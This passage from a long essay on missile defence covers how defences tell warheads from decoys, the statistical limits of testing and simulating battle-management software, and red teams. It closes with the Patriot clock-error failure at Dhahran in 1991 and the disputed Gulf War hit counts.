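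By the same calculation, extra sensors are of little use if the disguise leaves a separation of only 0.5 on each one, because the defence then needs 36 independent measurements to get back to 3. Repeating the same measurement doesn't add much, since the disguise is the same each time. Much therefore depends on whether the defence can measure a property that the attacker has not thought of or cannot practically disguise. Sessler and colleagues considered whether radar might detect the mechanical effects of a heavy warhead on its balloon, and still concluded that the balloons would work. A defender could reasonably answer that a new sensor might find something they had missed. Neither side can list every property that a future sensor could use, just as nobody can list every countermeasure.

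The defence can also watch the objects being released. The bus has to manoeuvre before it releases each warhead, and Kintner thought that a defence with good tracking data might work backwards from each object's path to how it left the bus. This might reveal which objects were decoys, or at least limit what the attacker could do. Tracking also forces the attacker to aim decoys at plausible targets, because the defence can ignore any object that will land somewhere harmless, such as a lake.

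But aiming every decoy separately takes time and fuel, so Kintner expected attackers to release a cluster of decoys around each warhead, all heading for roughly the same target. They could also fit decoys with small rockets to change course later, out of sight of the defence. He was unsure how useful the reconstruction would be. Like the temperature measurements, it depends on an assumption about the enemy, in this case how its bus behaves.

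The most complete solution to the decoy problem is to destroy the missile while it is still a single target, before it releases its warheads and decoys. The Office of Technology Assessment described a first stage of the SDI that would have used interceptors in orbit to attack both the rising rockets and the buses, the vehicles that release the warheads. The office expected the Soviet Union to respond with rockets that burned out faster and buses that released their warheads sooner, after which the United States would probably need lasers or other beam weapons.

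Speed is still the difficulty. According to the American Physical Society's panel, an interceptor launched from land, sea or air must typically start within about 500 km of the point of impact and fly at 5 km per second or more. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for an estimated 289 seconds, which gives such an interceptor some chance, but its newer solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 burns for only about 170. Interceptors in orbit can get closer, but most of them are over the wrong part of the earth at any moment, so the defence would need many hundreds or even thousands to be sure of having one in range of a single missile. Early interception depends on assumptions about how long a rocket burns instead of what a warhead looks like. That may well be an improvement, since it is harder to shorten a rocket's burn time than to change a warhead's appearance with paint.

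Finally, the defence could make its interceptors so cheap that it would not have to discriminate well. In the invented example, which calls for 85 shots, a defence with 20 interceptors would run out, but one with 200 would not. Kintner described an interceptor that its designers originally meant to weigh 15 pounds and cost very little, so that the defence could fire it freely at warheads and decoys alike. The version under development for attacking satellites had become much heavier and far more expensive. He thought the attacker would probably always be able to add decoys more easily than the defence could add interceptors.

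Kintner doubted that the distant telescopes could tell good decoys from warheads, and thought the interceptors would have to do it, since they would get closer. But the defence would then have to launch them before it knew whether there were any warheads to hit. A missile that could carry ten warheads could carry more than a hundred decoys instead. A first wave of decoys could use up the interceptors shortly before the real attack arrived.

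### How hard decoys are to build

All of this assumes that the attacker's decoys work. A decoy has to survive the launch, separate cleanly, take its proper shape in a vacuum and then behave like the objects around it for 20 minutes. It also takes up weight that could have gone to another warhead. If the attacker changes the warhead's appearance as well, the warhead must still survive re-entry and explode. Neither side can test its system against the other's real one before the war.

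Sessler and colleagues assumed that a country's skill with countermeasures would match its skill with missiles. They did not try to show that any particular country had solved these problems. One member of the panel explains in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* that a country may develop weapons unobserved, so analysts have to ask what it is capable of, given its technical skill.

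The premise is reasonable, within limits. An intercontinental missile is much more complicated than a balloon, and a government that spent years developing one would probably also work on getting it past the defence. In 1999, American intelligence agencies similarly expected countries such as North Korea to have countermeasures by the time they flight-tested their missiles, and thought Russia and China would probably be willing to sell the technology.

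But the premise sets no upper limit on what the attacker can do. An attacker that can build a decoy balloon may still not have one that opens correctly on the first attempt, on a missile that has flown only a few times. Engineers from a country with long experience in space may also underestimate how much they learned from failures.

In June 2024, North Korea claimed to have tested a missile with three separately guided warheads and a decoy. The American Physical Society's panel notes that South Korean video suggests the test failed, but regards the attempt as a sign that North Korea is committed to building decoys. The panel also acknowledges that North Korea had not demonstrated its more advanced countermeasures on a long-range missile.

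The attacker does not need a perfect disguise, however. In the invented example, the disguised warheads still scored higher than the decoys on average, and the program missed 84 per cent of them. A cruder disguise that moved their average only halfway, from 3 to 1.5, would still have made it miss half. An attacker who wants to destroy one city with ten warheads needs only one to get through, so poor disguises can be enough.

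Much of the dispute is about which countermeasures count as simple. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization (2000), which was then developing the system, said its task was to stop a limited attack with "unsophisticated countermeasures". Sessler and colleagues complained that the Pentagon would judge the first stage only against threats with no credible countermeasures, and they thought the countries in question could easily make the balloons they described. If hiding a warhead in a balloon counts as unsophisticated, the two sides disagreed about whether the system would work. Otherwise, they may have agreed about the system but disagreed about what North Korea could build.

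Kintner saw a more general mistake behind such arguments, the "last move fallacy", in which a designer answers the enemy's latest countermeasure and then assumes that the enemy will not respond. He recalled that supporters of the American defences of the 1960s had dismissed objections about decoys and vulnerable radars, and that supporters of the next system later accepted the same objections as the reason for a new design. He did not think, however, that every advantage disappears so quickly. Missile submarines had remained hard to find for decades, as their designers had predicted. A discrimination method could last as long if it relied on a property the attacker found very hard to change, but the methods Kintner examined relied on surface temperature, which is fairly easy to change.

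### What is public and what is secret

The physics of discrimination is public, and so is much about the equipment. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, lists infrared satellites and radars that work in several frequency bands. One of the radars, the Long Range Discrimination Radar, tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile in June 2025 and passed the data to the command network, which allowed a simulated interception. The Missile Defense Agency is developing the Discriminating Space Sensor, a satellite sensor meant to track objects and tell them apart in every phase of flight. An early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska, has received an upgrade for classifying objects.

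DOT&E's public report says that the homeland defence can handle a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, but it does not define "simple" or give miss rates or false-alarm rates. It also says that tests and simulations have included only a limited variety of realistic countermeasures. DOT&E planned to publish further information in a classified assessment in February 2026.

Information about discrimination has long been kept secret. In 1983 Kintner reported that supporters of infrared discrimination believed their three-wavelength method could not be deceived, and said they had already tested decoys that failed to fool it. They published neither the decoy designs nor the method. In 1988 the Defense Department refused to clear three chapters of the Office of Technology Assessment's study on countermeasures and the survival of the defence under attack. The office objected that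 the chapters contained nothing an enemy did not already have, and that withholding them stifled public debate. In 2010 Congress ordered a study of discrimination by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, and the Missile Defense Agency released an unclassified summary seven years later.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an attacker who knew which measurements went into the score, and where the threshold was, could adjust a decoy until it passed. But outsiders therefore can't check whether the agency's confidence is justified, and they can't settle its disagreement with the physicists from the published record.

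People with access to the secret files can look up how the program scored the decoys in American tests, and perhaps how it would score the decoys that American sensors have observed in foreign tests. But if the enemy has practised Rona's misimprinting, the decoys observed in its tests are not the ones it would use in an attack. The files may contain nothing about a decoy that has never left its factory, and a classifier that learns from examples instead of following written rules would have no examples of it.

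## What tests and simulations can show

Engineers can test a defence before a war by firing interceptors at targets or by running the software against simulated attacks. How much they learn depends on the number of tests and on how closely the tests resemble the real attack. Extra money can buy more tests, but how closely they resemble the real attack depends partly on what the enemy does.

### What a run of successes is worth

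Suppose a defence passes n tests in a row. If it fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of n straight successes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a failure rate if it would have made the observed run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that survives this rule, the 95 per cent upper bound:

> p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

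For more than a few tests, this is close to 3/n.

| Tests, all successful | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A defence that passes 20 tests in a row might still fail one time in seven. To show that it works 99 per cent of the time, testers need 299 successes in a row, or 473 tests if one fails.

The formula also applies only if every test is of the same system. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that once programmers modify software, earlier failure data no longer apply to it. Most engineers would give an old test some credit after a small change, but the formula gives no way to calculate how much.

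### Who chooses the situations

The bound holds only for the operational profile that the testers used, meaning how often each situation occurred in their tests. According to *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), any estimate from successful tests assumes, among other things, that the test cases match the inputs the software will receive in use.

For some software, engineers can measure the usage profile. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a telephone exchange, where they can count the calls at each hour of the day and write tests in the same proportions. Callers, unlike an enemy, don't study the exchange for weaknesses to exploit.

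An enemy may choose a type of attack that engineers have not tested. For example, a hypothetical defence might stop 95 per cent of attacks of types A, B and C, which its engineers have tested thoroughly, but only 20 per cent of attacks of type D, which nobody has tested.

| How the attack is chosen | Chance of stopping it |
|---|---|
| A, B or C, as in the tests | 95% |
| D one time in 100, otherwise A, B or C | 94% |
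| All four equally often | 76% |
| By an enemy who knows about D | 20% |

Each figure is an average over the four types, but an enemy who knows about D will use only D, which makes the 95 per cent irrelevant. A thousand more tests of A, B and C would make the 95 per cent more precise but would not change the 20 per cent.

If the enemy has only an even chance of finding out about D, and otherwise picks one of the four at random, the defence stops about 48 per cent of attacks. The engineers can't calculate how much the enemy's possible ignorance of D helps the defence, because they don't know about D either.

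They could instead test each type separately and report the worst result. Showing a 95 per cent success rate against one type takes 59 successes in a row. Doing this for all 1,023 mixtures of the ten countermeasures counted earlier would take more than 60,000 tests, and these would cover only known countermeasures.

The Office of Technology Assessment met the same difficulty when it looked for a way to measure trust in SDI software. One proposal, from Parnas, was to estimate the probability that a catastrophic flaw remained after testing and to require that probability to be below, for example, one in 1,000. The office gave the example of a flaw that causes a defence to stop 1,000 or fewer warheads when it should stop 10,000. Testers would make the estimate by sampling at random from all the inputs the software might receive, so someone would first have to know what those inputs were. The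 office noted that, for a missile defence, this means understanding the threat and the countermeasures.

### Limits that need no enemy

Testing is a weak way to establish that software is highly reliable, even when nobody is trying to make it fail. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of software on which lives depend, because they would require far too much testing.

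A common target for the most critical systems on an airliner is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one computer. Even a thousand computers running side by side would need 340 years. More modest targets are also out of reach. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* gives an example that requires 4.61 million hours of testing, or more than 500 years.

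Butler and Finelli considered two ways around this. One is to measure how the intervals between failures lengthen as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate. They found that these "reliability growth" models still need far too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the program, run them together, and use the output that most versions agree on. If two versions each failed independently in one hour out of 10,000, both would fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But this calculation depends on the failures being independent, which experiments cannot show at such low failure rates.

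In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who has no initial opinion about a program's failure rate and so gives every possible rate equal weight. If the program then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). After a thousand hours without a failure, the probability of another thousand is therefore only one half.

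A missile defence has one advantage over an airliner, which is that it has to work for less than an hour. Its owners don't need a failure rate of one in a billion, and many would be very happy with one in 20. At that level the formula requires 59 successful tests, which would be hard to carry out because of what each test would have to include.

### Why nobody can stage the battle

Parnas put the lack of a realistic test third in his 1985 list of the characteristics of SDI software. He compared it with military aircraft software. After even a minor change, engineers test that software on the ground and then in flights under near-battle conditions, but bugs still turn up in battle.

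A realistic test of a defence against a large attack would involve hundreds of missiles flying towards the United States at once, along with the enemy's real decoys. It would also include nuclear explosions in space, which might blind sensors and disrupt communications, and which a treaty has banned since 1963. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the first use of such a system would probably be its only use.

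Small-scale tests can leave out the conditions that cause failures. For Safeguard, the American missile defence of the 1970s, engineers installed a test version of the system on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, and tested it against one or two missiles at a time. The Eastport Study Group warned that computing systems with complex interactions may seem to work perfectly under a light load and then fail under a heavy one, when delays and faults combine in unexpected ways. With 2,000 missiles instead of two, many more of these combinations are possible.

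Testers cannot try every case. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the computer scientist John Shore calculated that checking every sum an eight-digit calculator can do, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years. The office also quoted a letter from people who designed and maintained switching systems at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. They wrote that new equipment rarely performed reliably when it first joined the telephone network, even though it had been rigorously tested and they could measure the network's operational profile.

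The Eastport panel replied that nobody had tested the American nuclear missile force at full scale either, but that people trusted it because they could infer its performance by adding up the results for single missiles. The panel hoped that a suitable design would allow the same inference for a defence.

### The flight-test record

The United States has tested parts of a defence against intercontinental missiles many times. Its present homeland system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. According to CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, the fire-control software combines data from sensors around the world, helps the operators plan an engagement, and sends updated target data to each interceptor in flight. The interceptor then releases a "kill vehicle", which finds the warhead with its own sensors and rams it.

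According to CSIS, the first successful interception, in 1999, used data from the test range, not the system's own sensors and battle management, to guide the interceptor close to the target. The kill vehicle did the rest by itself. The test showed that one object can hit another in space at enormous speed, which many people had doubted, but it provided no evidence about the battle-management software.

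Later tests used more of the real system. But flight-test planners choose the target, its decoys, its path and roughly when it will fly, so the engineers can prepare knowing much more about the attack than they would about a real one.

Public lists of GMD tests give 12 hits in about 20 attempts between 1999 and 2023. The agency changed the interceptors, radars and software several times over that period. If these had been 20 trials of one unchanging system, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 36 and 81 per cent. In several of the failures, the interceptor never left its silo or the kill vehicle never separated from its rocket, so the test ended before the system had to pick out a warhead. A supporter could fairly count only the tests since 2014, in which GMD has hit the target all four times, but with four successes the upper bound on the failure rate is still 53 per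 cent.

DOT&E's report for fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, lists no attempt by GMD to hit a real target. GMD's main flight test that year was the June test of the new Alaskan radar, in which the interception was simulated. DOT&E also repeats its complaint, made since fiscal 2022, that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a specific new capability rather than to be operationally realistic.

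The agency's approach makes sense for engineers who want to know whether a new radar works. But the results are more like a series of demonstrations and do not form a sample from any operational profile, so the formula for the upper bound doesn't really apply to them.

DOT&E reports that tests and simulations of Aegis, the ship-based system, have not covered all the expected threat types, threat features or attack sizes. Nobody has rigorously tested the whole network against a cyber-attack under realistic conditions. Since fiscal 2021 DOT&E has also warned that adversaries develop new threats faster than the agency develops targets and threat models to represent them.

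A shortage of money and equipment is part of the reason. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received the money to replace one of the ships that support such tests, and part of the money to replace a second. It expects the new ships to be fully operational in fiscal 2030 and 2031, while the first stage of Golden Dome is due by 2028.

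### The first Golden Dome tests

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, disclosed in August 2026 that the programme had held its first two large tests, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. He called them very promising but gave few details. Later that month, DefenseScoop reported, his deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and to strain the test ranges more than any earlier tests had.

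These are sensible things to test first. A system assembled from equipment that different services bought in different decades is likely to contain mismatches, and engineers can find those without knowing anything about the enemy. In *For Golden Dome to work*, Mineiro gives the example of a Mars spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of ground software used imperial units and another used metric. She argues for frequent "end-to-end" tests of Golden Dome, which would run the whole sequence from detecting a missile to destroying it, and notes that both houses of Congress have asked for such tests.

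An end-to-end test would probably have caught the mistake with the units, and it can show whether a satellite's warning reaches an interceptor in time. But passing such a test is weak evidence that the system can tell warheads from decoys unless the targets carry good decoys, and even then the test covers only decoys the testers thought of. White Sands is only about 160 km long, so the June test presumably used shorter-range or simulated targets instead of a missile on an intercontinental path.

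Gibson said the programme wanted to find out where the system fails and planned larger, more complex tests over the following year. Those tests depend on funding for fiscal 2027, which was still uncertain in August.

### Real software, simulated attacks

Simulation removes the limit on numbers. Commander Offutt had relied on it in his answer to Parnas in 1985, and the Eastport panel thought that with "unprecedented thoroughness and finesse" it could largely, though not completely, take the place of ordinary testing. The panel described the parts of such a simulator, which work together roughly like this:

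1. The simulator keeps a map of the true state of the battle, with the position and condition of every missile, warhead, decoy and satellite.
2. A model of each sensor takes from the map whatever that sensor could detect at that distance and angle. It leaves some objects out and adds errors to the rest.
3. The battle-management software receives these reports as if they came from real sensors, and issues its commands. This can be the very code that would run in a war.
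4. A model of the communications delivers the messages, and delays, garbles or loses some of them.
5. A model of each weapon works out which shots hit. The simulator updates the map and starts again.

The panel wanted several kinds of simulators. Very detailed ones might run far slower than real time and help to design a single sensor. Others would run in real time so that engineers could connect real radars and computers. DOT&E lists several ground tests of this kind, called "hardware-in-the-loop" tests, in 2025. The simplest simulators would run much faster than real time and simulate many battles. The panel also recommended deliberately causing failures during a simulated battle, as NASA does in training, to see how the software handles lost satellites and its own errors.

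Tests and simulations can find many faults. A simulator can reveal that a message arrives late when 500 missiles are in the air, which no affordable flight test would. Simulating the 60,000 tests that could not be run with real missiles might take a few days.

In a simulated test of battle-management software, only the program itself is real. Parnas and Madey's four-variable model describes the program with the relation SOF. The simulation's programmers decide which attacks can occur (NAT), what the sensors report about them (IN) and what the weapons do (OUT). They generally base the simulated enemy on the same threat model that the designers of the defence used.

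In the earlier example of the discrimination scores, the designers would give the simulated warheads the scores they expect. A million simulated battles would then give a very precise estimate of the average number of missed warheads, 0.7. But in a real attack with disguised warheads, the average would still rise to 8.4. The million runs would not reduce the uncertainty about whether the simulated battle resembled the real one.

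The Eastport panel wanted simulated attacks to be detailed enough to model "anticipated enemy actions", and a programmer can hardly write any other kind.

### Checking the simulation against reality

Engineers verify a simulator by checking that its code does what its specification requires, and validate it by checking its behavior against measurements of the real thing. For example, they might use the simulator to predict what a radar will report during a flight test, then fly the test and compare. This is partly why DOT&E wants realistic flight tests. After these checks, an independent body can accredit the simulator, which means certifying it for a particular use.

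Building a credible simulation takes a long time. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, describes the Joint Simulation Environment, which was meant to test the F-35 fighter in combat that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. The developers underestimated how hard it would be to make the simulation credible, abandoned their original design and started again. The second version succeeded, and Schmidt and Guertin call it a gold standard. By the time it was ready, manufacturers had built more than 1,000 F-35s.

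Missile defence is further behind. DOT&E reports that independent bodies are accrediting the agency's models faster than before, but Patriot, which protects troops and bases against shorter-range missiles, still has no accredited model. The models of debris from successful interceptions also lack validation. Each hit adds a cloud of fragments that the software must tell apart from the remaining warheads, and engineers can measure a real cloud only by hitting something. The agency was developing a detailed digital simulation of the entire system, but withdrew the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it the next year. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

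More money could close these gaps, because they concern American equipment and ordinary physics. Enemy missiles are harder to model, because engineers can validate the models only against what American sensors have recorded of the missiles' tests.

The Office of Technology Assessment remarked that nobody would license a pilot who had only flown a simulator. Airlines now train experienced pilots for a new type of airliner almost entirely in simulators. They can do so because the manufacturer has measured how the real aircraft behaves, and it will keep behaving that way.

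### Looking for the attacks nobody thought of

If the simulated enemy is too much like the designers, one remedy is to have other people play the enemy. The Eastport panel urged the SDI office to put substantial resources into "red teams", which devise attacks to defeat the defence, and noted that the office had already decided to do so.

A red team can find what the designers overlooked, took for granted or avoided thinking about. It may have an advantage over the real enemy because it can read the source code. A single successful attack proves that the software is vulnerable, if a real enemy could build what the attack requires. Failing to find one proves much less, because the team may have run out of time, or its members may share the designers' assumptions after attending the same universities and reading the same intelligence reports.

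Comparing the findings of two red teams gives an estimate of how many weaknesses both have missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate fish populations. Suppose one team finds 20 weaknesses and a second team, working separately, finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five remain.

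The estimate assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams do not think alike. If both overlook the same sort of weakness, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. In the extreme case, two teams with identical training produce identical lists, and the estimated number of undiscovered weaknesses is zero. A third team with a different background would be a better check than a longer search by the first two, but nobody can recruit a team with the background of the enemy's engineers.

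The Eastport panel also recommended building several rival simulators, with universities and other independent groups checking them. It did not want a single central facility, partly because secrecy there would restrict access and narrow the facility's focus. If two simulators give different results for the same attack, at least one is wrong. Looking for the reason is a good way to find programming errors and points on which the builders guessed differently.

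Comparing simulators does not expose guesses that all the builders share. Five simulators that take the burn time of the enemy's rockets from the same intelligence estimate will agree with one another and may all be wrong. The panel made such shared errors harder to avoid by asking for common models, so that similar inputs would give similar results in every simulator. Common models make it easier to connect the simulators and compare their results, but they also remove some of the differences that make a comparison informative. Rival simulators would be more useful if their builders also worked from different threat models.

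A computer can do part of the red team's work by searching for attacks that succeed. Engineers describe an attack with a set of adjustable numbers, such as the number of missiles, their launch times and the temperature of the decoys. A search program runs a simulated battle, changes the numbers slightly, keeps the changes that let more warheads through, and repeats this many thousands of times. This addresses the problem of averages, because the program looks for the worst case regardless of how often it would come up by chance. If one attack in a million defeats the defence, testers who sample at random need about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A search guided by partial successes may find one much sooner.

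DOT&E similarly asks the agency for "parametric" threats, whose features testers can vary methodically. Schmidt and Guertin suggest that artificial intelligence could generate test cases, explore unusual combinations and imitate an enemy's jamming or cyber-attacks. They also caution that most tools for automating realistic tests are still close to prototypes.

A search of this kind can only vary the settings built into the simulator. If the simulator has a setting for the temperature of a decoy but none for the moon, the search will never reproduce the false alarm that the moon caused in 1960. Some of the attacks it does find will exploit errors in the simulator and would fail in reality, so people have to check them. A language model or a red team might propose a new setting, which the search can then explore thoroughly. The two methods work better together than either does alone, but they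 will still miss any condition that nobody thinks to add.

### Testing software that keeps changing

The discussion so far has assumed that the software stays the same long enough to be tested. Schmidt and Guertin argue that this is less and less true of American weapons. In 2024 the Navy updated the combat software of Aegis ships while they were at sea. Commanders want such changes in days or weeks, and each one may break something that worked before. Citing the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, they say there is a growing gap between how fast the armed services can field software and how fast anyone can test it.

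Their remedy is to test continuously. Every change to the code would automatically trigger regression tests, which check that the software still does everything it could do before. Updates would go first to a limited group of users, who could return to the old version if something went wrong. They also want the Pentagon to keep its test office, DOT&E, independent and adequately staffed, and they criticize its recent cuts there. Both have directed DOT&E, so they are hardly neutral about its budget, but the office's own list of untested features supports their view that there is too little testing.

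Continuous testing would work better for some parts of missile-defence software than for others, because a trial release is useful only if its users come across the faults. The tracking software is used every day, since the radars also follow satellites, and the Missile Defense Agency collects data when the Air Force test-launches its own intercontinental missiles. If an update makes the tracking worse, somebody will probably notice within days. The parts that pick out warheads among decoys and assign interceptors to them are used much less in peacetime, so a fault there could go unnoticed until an attack.

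Regression tests also cover only the attacks that someone has put into them. Suppose engineers change the discrimination software to cope with a newly discovered decoy, and the change makes it worse against another decoy that is not in the tests. The new version would pass every regression test and go out to the radars the same week.

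## Correcting the software after the enemy adapts

The fourth item in Parnas's 1985 list of the SDI system's characteristics was that nobody could fix the software during the battle, because the war would last only 30 to 90 minutes. He thought that software became reliable only through repairs made in the field. Such repairs were normal for military programs, he wrote. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

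In a longer war, or between wars, repair is the usual remedy for an incomplete specification. The enemy does something unexpected, and engineers revise the threat model and the program to match. Several things have to go right:

1. The defence survives the surprise, so that there are still people to make the correction and equipment to install it on.
2. Somebody records what happened. Crews' reports help, but engineers also need to know what the radar measured and what the program did with it.
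3. Engineers find the cause. From the ground, a miss looks much the same whether the program ignored the warhead, searched in the wrong place or guided the interceptor badly.
4. They change the program and test the new version, including against the older threats.
5. The new version reaches every unit, and the crews install it.

### The Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reports that it also wounded 97 people. No Patriot interceptor was launched. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation for Congress, gives enough dates to follow the attempted software repair almost day by day.

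The Army originally wanted Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. A battery would move often to avoid detection, so the designers expected it to run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries stayed in place and faced Scuds flying at about five times the speed of sound. Patriot had received some upgrades for short-range ballistic missiles in the late 1980s, but it had never engaged a Scud in combat.

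Patriot's program searches for a missile only within a small region around the predicted position, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the program had to convert this count into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, as 1/3 is in decimal, and the computer, a 1970s design, kept only 24 bits. Cutting off the rest loses about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted. There are 36,000 tenths in an hour:

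> 36,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.0034 seconds lost per hour

The table gives GAO's figures for the resulting shift of the range gate. They correspond to a Scud flying at about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

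Officials told GAO that Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50 per cent, which takes about 20 hours. The battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours. A shift of 55 metres was 20 per cent of the gate's length, so the gate was about 275 metres long, and after 100 hours it was off by two and a half times that length.

An earlier, incomplete correction to Patriot's software helped cause the failure. When programmers adapted Patriot to fast missiles, they put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the program but missed others. As the numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained later in 1992, the program was therefore subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one. The program only needs the time between two radar looks, so the slow clock would have mattered little if the error had affected both looks equally and cancelled out.

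The new correction took 15 days to arrive:

| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 February | The Patriot Project Office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours |
| 16 February | The office releases corrected software |
| 21 February | The office warns users that "very long run times" can shift the range gate |
| 25 February | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26 February | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

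Diagnosing the problem and programming the fix took five days. Delivering it took another ten, because the Army had to arrange flights and trucks during the war. The fighting stopped two days after the software arrived.

The data came from Israel because the American batteries recorded none. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Each installation of new software shut the system down for at least an hour or two, and the Army changed the software six times during the conflict.

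The crew at Dhahran could have managed without the new software by restarting the computer, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero. But the warning of 21 February did not specify how many hours counted as "very long". Army officials had corrected the program's arithmetic but still wrongly assumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose its targets. They had not used the Israeli data to calculate the limit, although a 20 per cent shift after eight hours implies a 50 per cent shift after 20 hours.

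This error was fairly easy to correct. Iraq had not caused it and could not respond to the correction. It was the same at every battery, grew steadily with time and came from a single calculation. Engineers would probably need longer to find the cause of a failure produced by an enemy's countermeasure, and the enemy might have another countermeasure ready by then.

### Missiles that broke up by accident

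Patriot's other difficulty in the Gulf War came from Iraq's "Scuds", most of which were a modified version called the Al-Hussein. To double the range to about 600 km, Iraqi engineers had cut the warhead from roughly 1,000 kg to 300 kg and lengthened the fuel tanks. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) explains why the Al-Hussein usually broke apart as it re-entered the atmosphere. It came down faster than an ordinary Scud, so the air pressed on it harder. The lighter warhead also moved its centre of gravity backwards, which made it less stable, and it may have entered the air at an angle instead of nose first.

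The warhead then fell ahead of a stream of debris, sometimes in a spiral. For the defence, the debris acted like decoys and the spiral like a manoeuvre. Israeli officers studied the engagements during the war, partly to stop crews wasting interceptors on debris.

As far as anyone knows, Iraq only wanted a missile that could fly further. The Al-Hussein is an exception to Rona's rule that countermeasures depend on knowing the other side's forces, since a badly built missile defeated assumptions that its builders may never have heard of. Patriot's designers could perhaps have foreseen this, because the German V-2 also often broke up on re-entry. As with the moon over Greenland, the relevant fact was already known.

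### Counting the hits

About 80 Iraqi missiles came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews fired at about 44 of them. The number they stopped is still disputed. The US Army reported a success rate of 96 per cent in March 1991, 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992.

In April 1992, GAO told Congress that the two main documents behind the Patriot project manager's claim of 70 per cent did not support it (*Operation Desert Storm*, 1992). In September, a GAO report also called *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 per cent of the engagements, or four of 44. It found weaker evidence in another 16 per cent. Moshe Arens, the Israeli defence minister during the war, and General Dan Shomron, the chief of staff, later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one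 Scud over Israel.

Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, used television footage to estimate how far Patriots exploded from Scud warheads. A Scud at high altitude moves about 70 metres between two frames of video, and they used this distance as a scale. They counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the warhead appeared at least three times this distance, or about 210 metres, from the centre of the Patriot's explosion. The Scud might have moved up to 70 metres between the explosion and the first frame that showed it, so the true gap was at least about 140 metres. A Patriot explosion destroys its target only within 5 to 10 metres. The videos showed many clear misses and a few hits that left the warhead intact.

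Critics objected to almost every step of this method. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, which grew out of an American Physical Society panel, reviewed the technical objections and found them largely unconvincing. A reply, *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, argues that the criteria for success virtually guaranteed a finding of complete failure, and that the debate hardly matters any more because Patriot has had two major upgrades since the war.

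The debate still matters for repair, because engineers can't correct failures recorded as successes, and an army that believes it is stopping 96 per cent of the missiles has little reason to look for faults in its software. When an interceptor's signal stopped at the expected moment, the operator's screen showed a symbol for an explosion. Patriot's chief engineer told GAO that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a kill and the system would still record a kill. The Army also treated the absence of damage on the ground as evidence of success. In Saudi Arabia, however, one engineer examined only about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, when people had often filled in the craters.

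### Missile defence in Ukraine

The Gulf War lasted six weeks, which gave neither side much time to adapt. Russia has been firing ballistic missiles at Ukraine for more than four years.

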